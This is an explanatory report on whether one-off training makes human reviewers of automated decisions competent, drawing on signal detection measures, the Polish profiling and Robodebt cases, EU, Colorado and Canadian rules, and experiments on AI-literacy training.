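# One-off training and the competence of human reviewers of high-stakes automated decisions

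## What does a reviewer have to be able to do, and what would a certificate have to prove?

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks what a computer system has concluded about someone and has the power to overrule it. Public bodies and companies use such systems to help decide who gets a benefit, a job interview, a loan, a hospital scan or release from custody. Laws increasingly require reviewers to have training, but often do not state whether one course at the start is enough. That depends on what the review involves.

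Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office opens a file in which an automated system recommends stopping a claimant's housing benefit. The system compared her declared income with her tax records and found €1,900 undeclared. The money is back pay for work she did before her claim began. Under the office's rules it does not count, so the recommendation is wrong. The summary screen shows only the mismatch, and the payslip that explains it is two clicks away. To get this right, the caseworker must doubt the recommendation enough to open the payslip, recognise back pay, know the rule about it, and then reject the recommendation, which may mean writing a justification.

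This caseworker is a *reviewer*, a person who checks an automated output about someone and can confirm, change or reject it. Her *onboarding* is the training she received once, before or at the start of the job. If she confirms the recommendation, she makes a *commission error*, which means following an automated output that is wrong. An *omission error* means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, another claimant's benefit may be too low because the birth of his child never reached the database, and nobody checks his case because no flag appears.

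Both errors often stem from *automation bias*, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) quote an older description of it as using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They add that the bias is most likely with a reliable system, because a person whose system is nearly always right has good reason to direct her attention elsewhere. A reviewer can therefore develop the bias without being lazy or ignorant.

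*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three things people expect of human oversight, each harder than the one before: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and making better decisions with the system than either would make alone. The caseworker's job is to detect errors, so a certificate would have to be evidence that she can do that.

### Completion and competence

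Most training ends in a *certificate of completion*, which proves that a person attended a course, with or without a quiz. A *certification of competence* is a finding, based on tested performance, that a person can do the task to a stated standard. *Recertification* renews that finding after a new test, a set period or a set amount of further training. To test the caseworker's competence, an examiner would give her a stack of files, some with wrong recommendations, and record which recommendations she rejects, rather than quiz her on what automation bias is.

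Employers have a reason to prefer the quiz, since it costs little and works the same way in every office. Regulators face a similar choice. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe it as a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources because people oversee AI in so many different settings.

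An employer who treats onboarding as proof of competence assumes that the course taught the skill, that the skill lasts, and that the job stays the one the course prepared people for. Any of these assumptions can be wrong even if the others are right. A course on data protection law and the history of the system may produce reviewers who have never seen a wrong recommendation. A reviewer who learned to spot back pay in January may not see a case of it until November, and may have lost the skill by then. This is *skill decay*, the loss of a trained skill during a period when a person neither uses it nor is tested on it. It differs from *deskilling*, in which a reviewer can no longer work out a claimant's entitlement unaided because the system now does it for her.

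Even a reviewer who has forgotten nothing can become less competent, because the job can change. The agency may replace the model, or parliament may rewrite the income rules. Gaube and colleagues note that a system's performance can also degrade over time without any deliberate change, which engineers call model drift. After such changes, the system makes different errors from the ones she learned to spot.

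The claims need to be kept separate because they call for very different remedies. A yearly refresher does nothing to fix a course that never worked, and a yearly test is little help if a new model is introduced a month later.

### Four numbers for one reviewer

To find out whether a reviewer can do the job, a tester needs cases with known answers. These can include *seeded errors*, which are wrong outputs the tester places among real cases. The tester then measures the reviewer's *catch rate*, the share of the system's wrong outputs that she rejects, and her *false alarm rate*, the share of its correct outputs that she rejects. The tester needs both rates because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

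Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology concerned with telling signal from noise, turns these two counts into two further measures. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check AI outputs. The theory assumes that every file raises some doubt in the reviewer. Wrong outputs raise more doubt on average than correct ones, but the levels of doubt overlap, and in the simplest version both follow bell curves of the same width. The reviewer rejects an output whenever her doubt exceeds a certain level.

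*Discriminability*, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves: how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones, whatever her readiness to object. The *threshold*, written c, is how much doubt she needs before rejecting, and the theory measures it from the midpoint between the peaks. The formulas are:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

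Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A reviewer who catches 80% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of right ones has d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 ≈ 2.12 and c = −½ × (0.84 − 1.28) ≈ 0.22. Her positive c means she leans somewhat towards accepting outputs, whereas a negative c would mean she leans towards rejecting them.

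If only her threshold rises, to about 1.06, her catch rate for bad recommendations falls to 50% and her false alarm rate to about 1.7%. Her d′ stays at 2.12, which means she can still tell good recommendations from bad ones as well as before.

The table compares her with two other reviewers on 1,000 recommendations to stop a benefit, of which 50 are wrong. All the figures are illustrative.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Wrong outputs caught (of 50) | Right outputs rejected (of 950) | Correct decisions |
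|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh from the course | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 40 | 95 | 89.5% |
| Threshold has risen | 50% | 1.7% | 2.12 | 1.06 | 25 | 16 | 95.9% |
| Knowledge has faded | 61% | 24% | 1.00 | 0.22 | 31 | 224 | 75.7% |
| Confirms everything | 0% | 0% | not defined | not defined | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |

The last column shows the problem with certifying reviewers by overall accuracy, which mostly rewards agreement with the system when wrong outputs are rare. The reviewer whose threshold has risen scores higher than she did just after the course, although 25 people now wrongly lose a benefit, up from 10. Someone who confirms every output also scores higher than the newly trained reviewer.

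A reviewer's catch rate can fall because their knowledge has faded or because their threshold for flagging a decision has risen. Fading knowledge raises the false alarm rate, while a higher threshold lowers it, so a tester who records both rates can tell which has happened.

The higher threshold lets through 15 more wrongful stops and avoids 79 needless rejections, so it is a mistake only if a wrongful stop does more than about five times the harm of a needless rejection. Most people would probably put the ratio much higher when someone's rent money is at stake, but somebody has to decide it. The "stated standard" in a certification of competence therefore has to cover both the rate of wrongful stops let through and the rate of needless rejections.

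Retraining on back pay and income rules would help the reviewer whose knowledge has faded, because it addresses d′. The reviewer whose threshold has risen already knows this material. She notices the same oddity in the file but lets it pass. If her threshold (c) stayed at 1.06, retraining would have to raise her d′ from 2.12 to about 3.80 to bring her catch rate back to 80%. That is a large gain to expect from a refresher course, so it would be more sensible to find out why her threshold rose.

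The design of the system may also affect how much evidence a reviewer needs before accepting a conclusion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles in which they had to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor d′, a measure of how well people distinguished sets with the theme from sets without it, differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to accept a theme than people who worked alone, by between 0.19 and 0.34 on the c scale, which measures that threshold. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift in threshold.

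Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge had no effect on c. This is the closest evidence here for the view that knowledge and threshold need separate treatment, but the task was quite different from work in a benefits office. The participants were members of the public solving 20 puzzles in about half an hour, and a "hit" meant spotting a theme, not rejecting a machine's error. Benk and Miller also didn't try to retrain anyone. Their result makes it doubtful that a knowledge course would correct a shifted threshold, but doesn't rule it out.

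The same two measures are also used in research where the overseer is an AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check recommendations, sets out two rival predictions about long, rigorous-looking reasoning. One is that it makes flawed recommendations harder to tell from sound ones, and the other is that it makes the overseer more willing to reject both. A catch rate alone could not show which prediction is right.

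### What a course can and cannot supply

So far the caseworker has had a working reject button and time to use it. Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight reduces risk only if the person meets four conditions. She needs *causal power*, the ability to change the outcome. She needs *epistemic access*, which is enough knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing and how to put it right. She needs *self-control*, the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which a bored or exhausted person may not manage. And she needs *fitting intentions*, meaning that she wants to do the job properly.

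Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of four conditions. They think it works through those conditions, since a competent person is more likely to stay informed and attentive and to use her powers well. They also think training could in principle help with all four. That seems right, but training can help much more with some conditions than with others.

A course can help most with epistemic access. It can teach reviewers the income rules, the system's limits and examples of its past failures, but they still will not see the payslip if the software leaves it out.

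Training mostly cannot give a reviewer causal power. A course can show her how to use the controls she has, but only the agency can give her the authority to stop a decision. *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, says that in public benefits, the person overseeing a system must have actual power to intervene in its decisions.

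Training can help reviewers with self-control by teaching them to notice when their attention is slipping, but it can't give them more time. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) imagines a qualified reviewer who has to oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long. She would have to read 21 pages a minute.

Reviewers' intentions are difficult to certify because a course can explain the purpose of the role, but an employer can soon undo that lesson. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and sent out debt notices, much as in the housing benefit example. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) reports that staff had, at least in theory, the power and understanding to override the system.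 Many still processed notices without a proper review, under targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. Even a seemingly careful rule can discourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must file a report after every override may let an output stand because they fear they could not justify changing it.

### The Polish profiling system

Poland had nearly all of these problems at once. From 2014 to 2019, its public employment service used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined the help they could apply for. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software scored answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest during an interview. About a third of people were given the third profile,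 which excluded them from most programmes, and they had no right of appeal. The safeguard was that the counsellor could change the profile.

Counsellors altered only 0.58% of profiles, according to early ministry figures. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so for about half of them, not knowing how can't have been the obstacle. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point to the burden of overriding a profile. The counsellor had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it registered every change.

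Counsellors also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. AlgorithmWatch, in *Poland*, names lack of time as the main reason staff rarely overrode the result, along with fear of repercussions from supervisors.

The EDPS lists insufficient training among the causes of the problem, along with excessive workloads and unclear guidance on when to override. The ministry's handbook allowed counsellors to change a profile when a person's attitude did not seem to match his answers, which taught them to suspect the jobseeker more than the algorithm. A better course could have corrected that. But the EDPS also reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, and under such a manager even a well-trained counsellor would have lacked the causal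 power to change a profile.

In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found counsellors who were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it, so the staff do not seem to have simply trusted the machine. The paper traces their reluctance partly to policy and to how the offices worked. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, groups the influences on frontline oversight into those related to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A course for counsellors mainly addresses professionalism.

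The 0.58%, however, is the share of classifications that counsellors overrode, not the share of errors they caught. Without a count of the wrong classifications, it is consistent both with counsellors who caught most of the errors of a very accurate system and with counsellors who caught almost none. It also excludes anything staff did before the score appeared. For instance, the questionnaire had no box for homelessness, and counsellors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that one way round this was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automated score. In those cases human judgement overruled the system and denied the person most forms of help, but the ministry's count of overrides would not necessarily have included them.

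## What training does the law require, and must it be repeated?

Most rules on human review require reviewers to have some training, but few require them to repeat it. None of the statutes and government directives in the table below requires reviewers to show, on cases with known answers, that they can catch the system's mistakes. The European Union's AI Act comes closest because it requires competence as well as training, but it doesn't say how to test it. Canada's federal government has gone furthest on repetition, with recurring courses for the systems that affect people most.

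The rules differ in legal force. The AI Act is binding law, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed the Act's duties on reviewers. In the United States, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Canadian departments follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which is an internal government instruction. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, is non-binding guidance for EU institutions.

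| Rule | Who needs training | In what | Must it recur? | Does anyone test the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | People assigned to oversee a high-risk system | Not specified | No interval | No test, though they must have the "necessary competence" |
| AI Act, Article 4, as amended in 2026 | Staff and others who operate or use AI for an organisation | AI literacy | No interval | No, and nobody has to reach a set level |
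| Colorado's Act | People who review adverse decisions | How to conduct the review | No interval | No |
| Canada's directive (2023 version), level III | Employees who review, explain and oversee the system | The system's design, function and implementation | No, but they must complete courses | No |
| Canada's directive (2023 version), level IV | The same employees | The same | Yes | No, only whether they completed the training |
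| EDPS checklist (guidance) | Users of the system | Its limits and past failures, ethics, automation bias | Onboarding only; the one refresher is for top management | Yes, it suggests periodic tests |

### The AI Act asks for competence but sets no test

The AI Act deals with reviewers in two places. Article 26(2) (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires *deployers*, the organisations that use an AI system, to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". High-risk systems include those with sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, so the article would cover the caseworker in the housing benefit example.

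The article lists competence and training separately, which suggests that completing training does not prove competence. This is probably the best textual argument that European law already requires skill. But the article sets no standard for competence and assigns nobody to check it, so an employer could offer a certificate of completion as evidence of both.

Article 14 concerns what the system and its safeguards make possible. According to the guide *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 14(4) lists five capabilities that oversight measures must enable. The first is understanding the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitoring how it runs. But a measure can enable something the reviewer never does. For example, a stop button lets her halt the system even if she wouldn't recognise when to press it.

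The way auditors check compliance therefore matters. Langer and colleagues contrast checklists with empirical tests and give examples of items a checklist for Article 14 might include. One is that the overseer knows about her tendency to overtrust AI outputs, and another is that she "has received adequate training" to understand the system's capacities and limitations. An auditor could tick both after looking at a syllabus and an attendance list, but would need an empirical test to learn whether the caseworker would open the payslip.

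Employers do not have to meet these duties yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but nine days before that date the EU published the regulation postponing them. Recital 40 gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

Some systems may stay outside the rules for longer. Under recital 39, a company that lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep supplying the same type and model without new obligations until the design changes significantly. An employer could still be using an unchanged hiring tool from 2026 in 2029, and Article 26(2) may not apply to the people who review its output.

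The regulation also allows the Commission to limit some requirements for AI in products such as medical devices, where other EU law protects people at least as well. It can limit Article 14 in this way but not Article 26, so a hospital would still need a competent person to check what the AI concluded from a scan.

### A weaker duty on AI literacy

The regulation also rewrote Article 4, which applies to staff who use AI, whether or not they review decisions. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Now they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Recital 8 explains that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones.

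That argument is reasonable for a shop whose staff use a chatbot to write product descriptions, but much less convincing for a caseworker who decides whether a claimant keeps her housing benefit. Article 26(2) is meant to address that difference, but until December 2027 only the weaker duty applies to the caseworker's training.

Recital 8 also describes AI literacy as something that starts with education and training and continues "in a lifelong learning manner". This is the closest the regulation comes to stating that one course is not enough. But recitals explain a law's purpose and do not create duties of their own. Article 4 sets no interval for training, so an employer that ran one course in 2026 could argue that it had taken measures. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations with common objectives for AI literacy,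 and these could include more detail on repetition.

### Colorado requires a trained reviewer

Colorado's Act gives people a right to ask for human review after an automated system has materially influenced an adverse decision about them, such as a refused loan or a terminated benefit. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and enough information to understand the system's output. She must also consider the relevant primary evidence available, which in the housing benefit case would include the payslip. The Act requires that she "is trained to conduct the review" and "does not default to the system output".

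The training requirement doesn't specify what the training must cover, how long it must last or when it expires, so on its face a single course would satisfy it. The ban on defaulting to the system's output is more demanding because it concerns what the reviewer does. A reviewer who confirmed every recommendation without checking it would break the ban, however much training she had. As in Poland, though, a low override rate alone would not prove that she had failed to check.

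More detail may come from the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which the department proposed on 11 August 2026. The law firm Duane Morris (2026) summarises the four topics in which a reviewer would need training:

- accuracy and objectivity in decision-making
- the information the tool considers
- the output's intended use, material limitations and categories of inputs
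- the subject matter of the case

The last topic comes closest to a standard of competence. The reviewer would have to know the subject well enough to judge whether more of the available evidence is worth examining, and to understand that evidence. The caseworker would need to know enough about income rules to realise that she should open the payslip. The draft describes what she should be able to do after training, but Duane Morris mentions no test of that ability and no date for repeating the course.

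The other proposed conditions address problems that training cannot fix. Wherever feasible, the reviewer must not have made the original decision or work under the person who did. Senior managers must not steer her decision, and the employer must protect her from retaliation. She may not use an automated decision-making tool in the review.

Colorado's draft would also require employers to record the reviewer's identity, authority, relevant training and decision, along with the evidence available to her. She would have to justify her decision in writing whether she approved, modified or overrode the output. In the Polish profiling system, by contrast, counsellors had to justify only changes, which made agreeing easier.

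One part of the draft could have the opposite effect. The Act requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the draft lists the availability of qualified reviewers among the factors in deciding what is reasonable. A company that has trained very few reviewers could cite the shortage as a reason not to offer a review. The draft limits this argument by putting the burden of proof on the company, letting no single factor decide the matter, and creating a presumption in favour of review where a decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need.

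The August text is a draft. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October, and the Act gives the Attorney General until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on human review. The provisions on the four topics and the training records could change before then.

The Act also has gaps that better training rules would not close. It excludes some activities related to fraud prevention, and an agency might argue that this exclusion covers a system used to find undeclared income. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, so a claimant who suspects that her reviewer had no training can't sue under it.

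### Canada ties training to impact

Canada's directive is the only one of these rules that explicitly requires repeated training. It sorts systems into four impact levels. In the 2023 version, level I requires no training, and level II requires only documentation about the system. At level III, training courses "must be completed". Level IV requires recurring courses and "a means to verify that training has been completed".

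Even at level IV, the department verifies only attendance. The directive sets no interval for "recurring" training, so a course every five years might count. Under the directive, though, a single course is not enough when decisions have effects that are often irreversible.

Under the 2023 version, a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, so the compulsory courses apply to the systems where the directive relies most on human judgement. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the questionnaire that determines the level. Departments answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation. A score above 50% of the risk points puts a system in level III, and a score above 75% puts it in level IV. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the system's risk score.

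That deduction can change what training reviewers need. A system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which is level III. With the deduction, it scores about 48%, which is level II, where the 2023 version does not require the course. Systems earn mitigation points for consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy measures. These are worth having, but better privacy protection does not make a reviewer more likely to notice a wrong output.

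According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government later amended the directive on 24 June 2025. An earlier consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed role-specific training for each employee who develops, uses, manages or makes decisions relating to a system. The draft would require training at every level. At levels III and IV, the training would recur and also cover technical aspects of the system, to keep employees' understanding up to date.

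The draft would therefore have extended repeated training to more reviewers, but it dropped the requirement to verify completion at level IV. Without that check, a department may not know who took the course. The draft also added a duty to document human overrides and use them to identify problems. The final directive numbers its sections differently from the draft, so its wording on training may differ too.

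It is also unclear how binding the directive is. Mabkhout, in *Directive*, describes government directives as lacking truly binding legal status, and uses this one as the example. The 2023 version does warn of consequences under the Financial Administration Act for non-compliance, but these are matters between the Treasury Board and a department, and may be little help to a person whose claim a poorly trained official has rejected.

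### What data protection regulators expect

Data protection law addresses the reviewer's competence indirectly, through its test of whether a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on automated decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on the new provisions, which the law firm Slaughter and May describes in *New ICO guidance on ADM*. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that superficial or token human oversight will not be enough under that guidance.

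UK data protection law defines an automated decision as one made without meaningful human involvement. If a caseworker merely clicks "confirm", the decision may legally count as automated even though her name is on it, and the agency then has to follow the rules for automated decisions. Employers therefore have a reason to want capable reviewers, since a reviewer who does not understand the output can hardly be meaningfully involved, but the definition does not include a way to check whether a reviewer is capable. In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the regulator, the ICO, called on businesses to review their use of automated decisions in recruitment, where a large volume of applications makes token review tempting.

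The Dutch regulator published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that human assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, which for the caseworker would mean the payslip.

The EDPS's checklist is the most specific about training. It lists mandatory onboarding on what the system can and cannot do and how it might fail, with exercises based on known failures. Training should also cover ethical decision-making and automation bias. The caseworker would practise on wrong outputs before meeting one in a real file.

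The checklist is less clear about training after onboarding. The only refresher it mentions is for top management. It says that lessons from failures should go into users' training, but not whether people who have already taken the course must be taught them. If they aren't, experienced staff could miss lessons that new recruits receive.

The checklist, however, goes further on testing than any of the laws. It suggests testing periodically how people decide without the system's help, and inserting artificial anomalies to see whether they respond. It also proposes the error detection rate as a performance indicator. An institution that did all this would have evidence of its reviewers' skill as well as their attendance. But the EDPS presents the checklist as a self-assessment tool and says it is not designed for formal compliance assessment, so an institution does not break a rule by leaving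 every box about testing empty.

### When the system changes, the reviewer's training may not

Training can be repeated at fixed intervals or when the system changes. The EDPS recommends re-evaluating oversight arrangements after every system update, because a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete.

When a system changes, the laws mostly require the system or its paperwork to be rechecked. The AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An update the provider planned for does not count, even if it changes the kinds of mistakes a reviewer has to look for. Canada requires departments to review the impact assessment when a system's functionality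 or scope changes. A higher impact level can bring stricter training duties, but a system that stays at the same level may make quite different errors after the change.

Colorado's Act requires developers to give deployers most of the information an employer would need to retrain reviewers at the right time. Developers must notify deployers of material updates within a reasonable time, including changes to the system's limitations, and provide instructions for human review where applicable. The Act does not say that reviewers must then receive new training.

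The draft rules could still be read as requiring repeat training after a system is updated, because reviewers would have to learn the output's material limitations and an update can change them. Suppose a reviewer takes the course in January and the developer releases a version with different weaknesses in June. Her employer would have a record of her training and might also have the system's version history, since the Act mentions version identifiers and changelogs among the records deployers may keep. An investigator could compare the two and ask whether she "is trained" to review the version she now uses.

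## Does an initial course make reviewers better at catching errors?

A record of training is useful evidence only if the training worked. Short lessons on the limits of AI can make people more willing to reject its output, but there is much less evidence that they help people tell wrong output from right. Practice with a system that fails seems to help more, though in small experiments it helped only with the kind of failure people had practised on. Researchers have also tested face-comparison courses that government agencies use, and the short ones did not improve accuracy.

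A convincing test of a course would have people who took it review a mix of outputs known to be right or wrong, and compare their decisions with those of similar people who had not taken it. Few studies do both, and the best-known trials with physicians have no untrained group.

### Physicians with AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training. The course covered what large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the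 other half, the researchers had put errors into three of the six. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

Physicians given correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given partly wrong advice also ranked the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

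These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group still received correct advice on three of its six cases. If it did as well as the first group on those three, the gap on the remaining three would be about 28 points. Some physicians may also never have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

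After 20 hours of training, these physicians still fell well short of catching every error. We can't tell from this trial whether the training helped, because everyone in it had taken the course. Untrained physicians might also have scored 73% on the same cases, or they might have scored 60%. The training did leave room for improvement. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), on-screen accuracy cues raised the scores of other AI-trained physicians by 7.6 points.

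In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection, arguing that wrong information from any source has this effect. A doctor who reads a mistaken diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may go wrong in the same way. The trial would have needed a third group that received the same errors under a colleague's name to separate the two explanations.

This is a good reason not to attribute all 14 points to automation bias. The distinction matters less for whether these physicians could work as reviewers, because an error they miss harms the patient whatever the reason. But it could change what a course should teach. If people are vulnerable to wrong suggestions in general, a lecture on how language models work doesn't address the cause, and it might be better to have reviewers practise forming their own view before they read the recommendation.

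A related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested whether trained physicians benefit from AI at all. Researchers randomly assigned 60 physicians to use either conventional resources alone or conventional resources plus a language model. All of them had at least 10 hours of training, including hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating content, according to the registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%.

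That is a very large gain, but it measures the model's effect on trained physicians, and again there was no untrained group. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues allows an indirect comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that access to GPT-4 gave physicians in that trial no measurable gain (76% with it, 74% without). Training may not explain the difference between the two trials, because Goh's physicians already scored 74% without the model, which left them far less room to improve, and they used a different model.

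The trial is also a poor guide to how well reviewers catch errors. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so someone who copied its answers would have outscored the average participant without catching any of its errors.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then had them rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Students whose accuracy stayed the same rated the AI as less influential than both of these groups did. This suggests that students noticed when the AI had changed their minds but not whether the change was an improvement. Like the trials with physicians, the study had no comparison group that went without the lecture.

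### What happens when there is an untrained group

Studies with a comparison group mostly involve students and much shorter training. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly divided 36 Estonian students in their last year of school into two groups. Nineteen spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and risks, and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only the general introduction. All the students then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, which was wrong in four of them.

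Students who had read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. But they also ignored 36.8% of the correct answers, compared with 19.1%, and that difference was statistically significant. The text seems to have made them more suspicious of ChatGPT in general without making them better at telling wrong answers from correct ones.

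This result is weak evidence about courses, because the training was only four minutes of reading. With 36 students and four wrong answers each, the study could also have missed a useful benefit. The text may not have got its main point across, since its readers felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments, by Chiang and Yin and by Morrill and Noetel, in which a short text did reduce reliance on wrong advice.

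A longer and more practical course had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop covered how language models fail. Pupils then practised on tasks unrelated to the later test, predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, trying it, judging the result and revising the prompt if necessary.

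Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, so its answers tended to be poor. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the inadequate prompts, while the other pupils accepted 66.7%. On the adequate prompts, the two groups did not differ reliably (74.4% and 79.2%). When workshop pupils did accept an inadequate prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, about twice as often as the other pupils.

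Both studies recorded how often people rejected bad items and how often they rejected good ones, so we can estimate discriminability and threshold from the group averages. The items were ChatGPT's answers in Puppart and Aru's study and the suggested prompts in Clerc and colleagues' study.

| Study and group | Bad items rejected | Good items rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru, introduction only | 44.1% | 19.1% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
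| Puppart and Aru, full text | 51.3% | 36.8% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Clerc and colleagues, no workshop | 33.3% | 20.8% | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Clerc and colleagues, workshop | 48.5% | 25.6% | 0.62 | 0.35 |

These figures are rough, but in both studies the trained group had a lower threshold for rejecting something. Discriminability was higher with training in the workshop study and lower in the other. The apparent gain from the workshop is uncertain, because its effect on inadequate prompts did not differ significantly from its effect on adequate ones.

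The pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers are more encouraging. Those from the workshop distinguished more sharply between answers to adequate and inadequate prompts, and here the difference between the groups was significant. This is some of the better evidence that a short course can improve judgement as well as raise suspicion. Its main weakness is that classes attended according to the school's timetable rather than by random assignment. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, so the groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the workshop.

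A one-sentence warning is sometimes enough to help people catch an AI's errors. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked people to classify fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. An AI offered recommendations and was wrong on 10 of 60 samples, always on samples with the same mix of cells. In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read beforehand that 20% of the recommendations were wrong. By the second half of the task, they were making fewer errors on those samples than students who had read nothing about accuracy. Other students read the same information phrased as 80% of the recommendations being correct, and their error rate did not differ significantly from either group's.

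A more general warning about errors and bias also helped in the second experiment. The third experiment added a group who worked without AI. They made fewer errors than people who had the AI and the warning, so the warning removed only part of the harm from the bad advice.

A warning may have worked at all because the task was easy to check. Participants had passed a practice test, the classification rule was simple and the evidence was on the screen, so they only had to look. Checking ChatGPT's answer to a maths puzzle, by contrast, took work and some ability. By the same logic, a warning might get the caseworker in the housing benefit example to open the payslip, but it would not teach her that back pay doesn't count as income.

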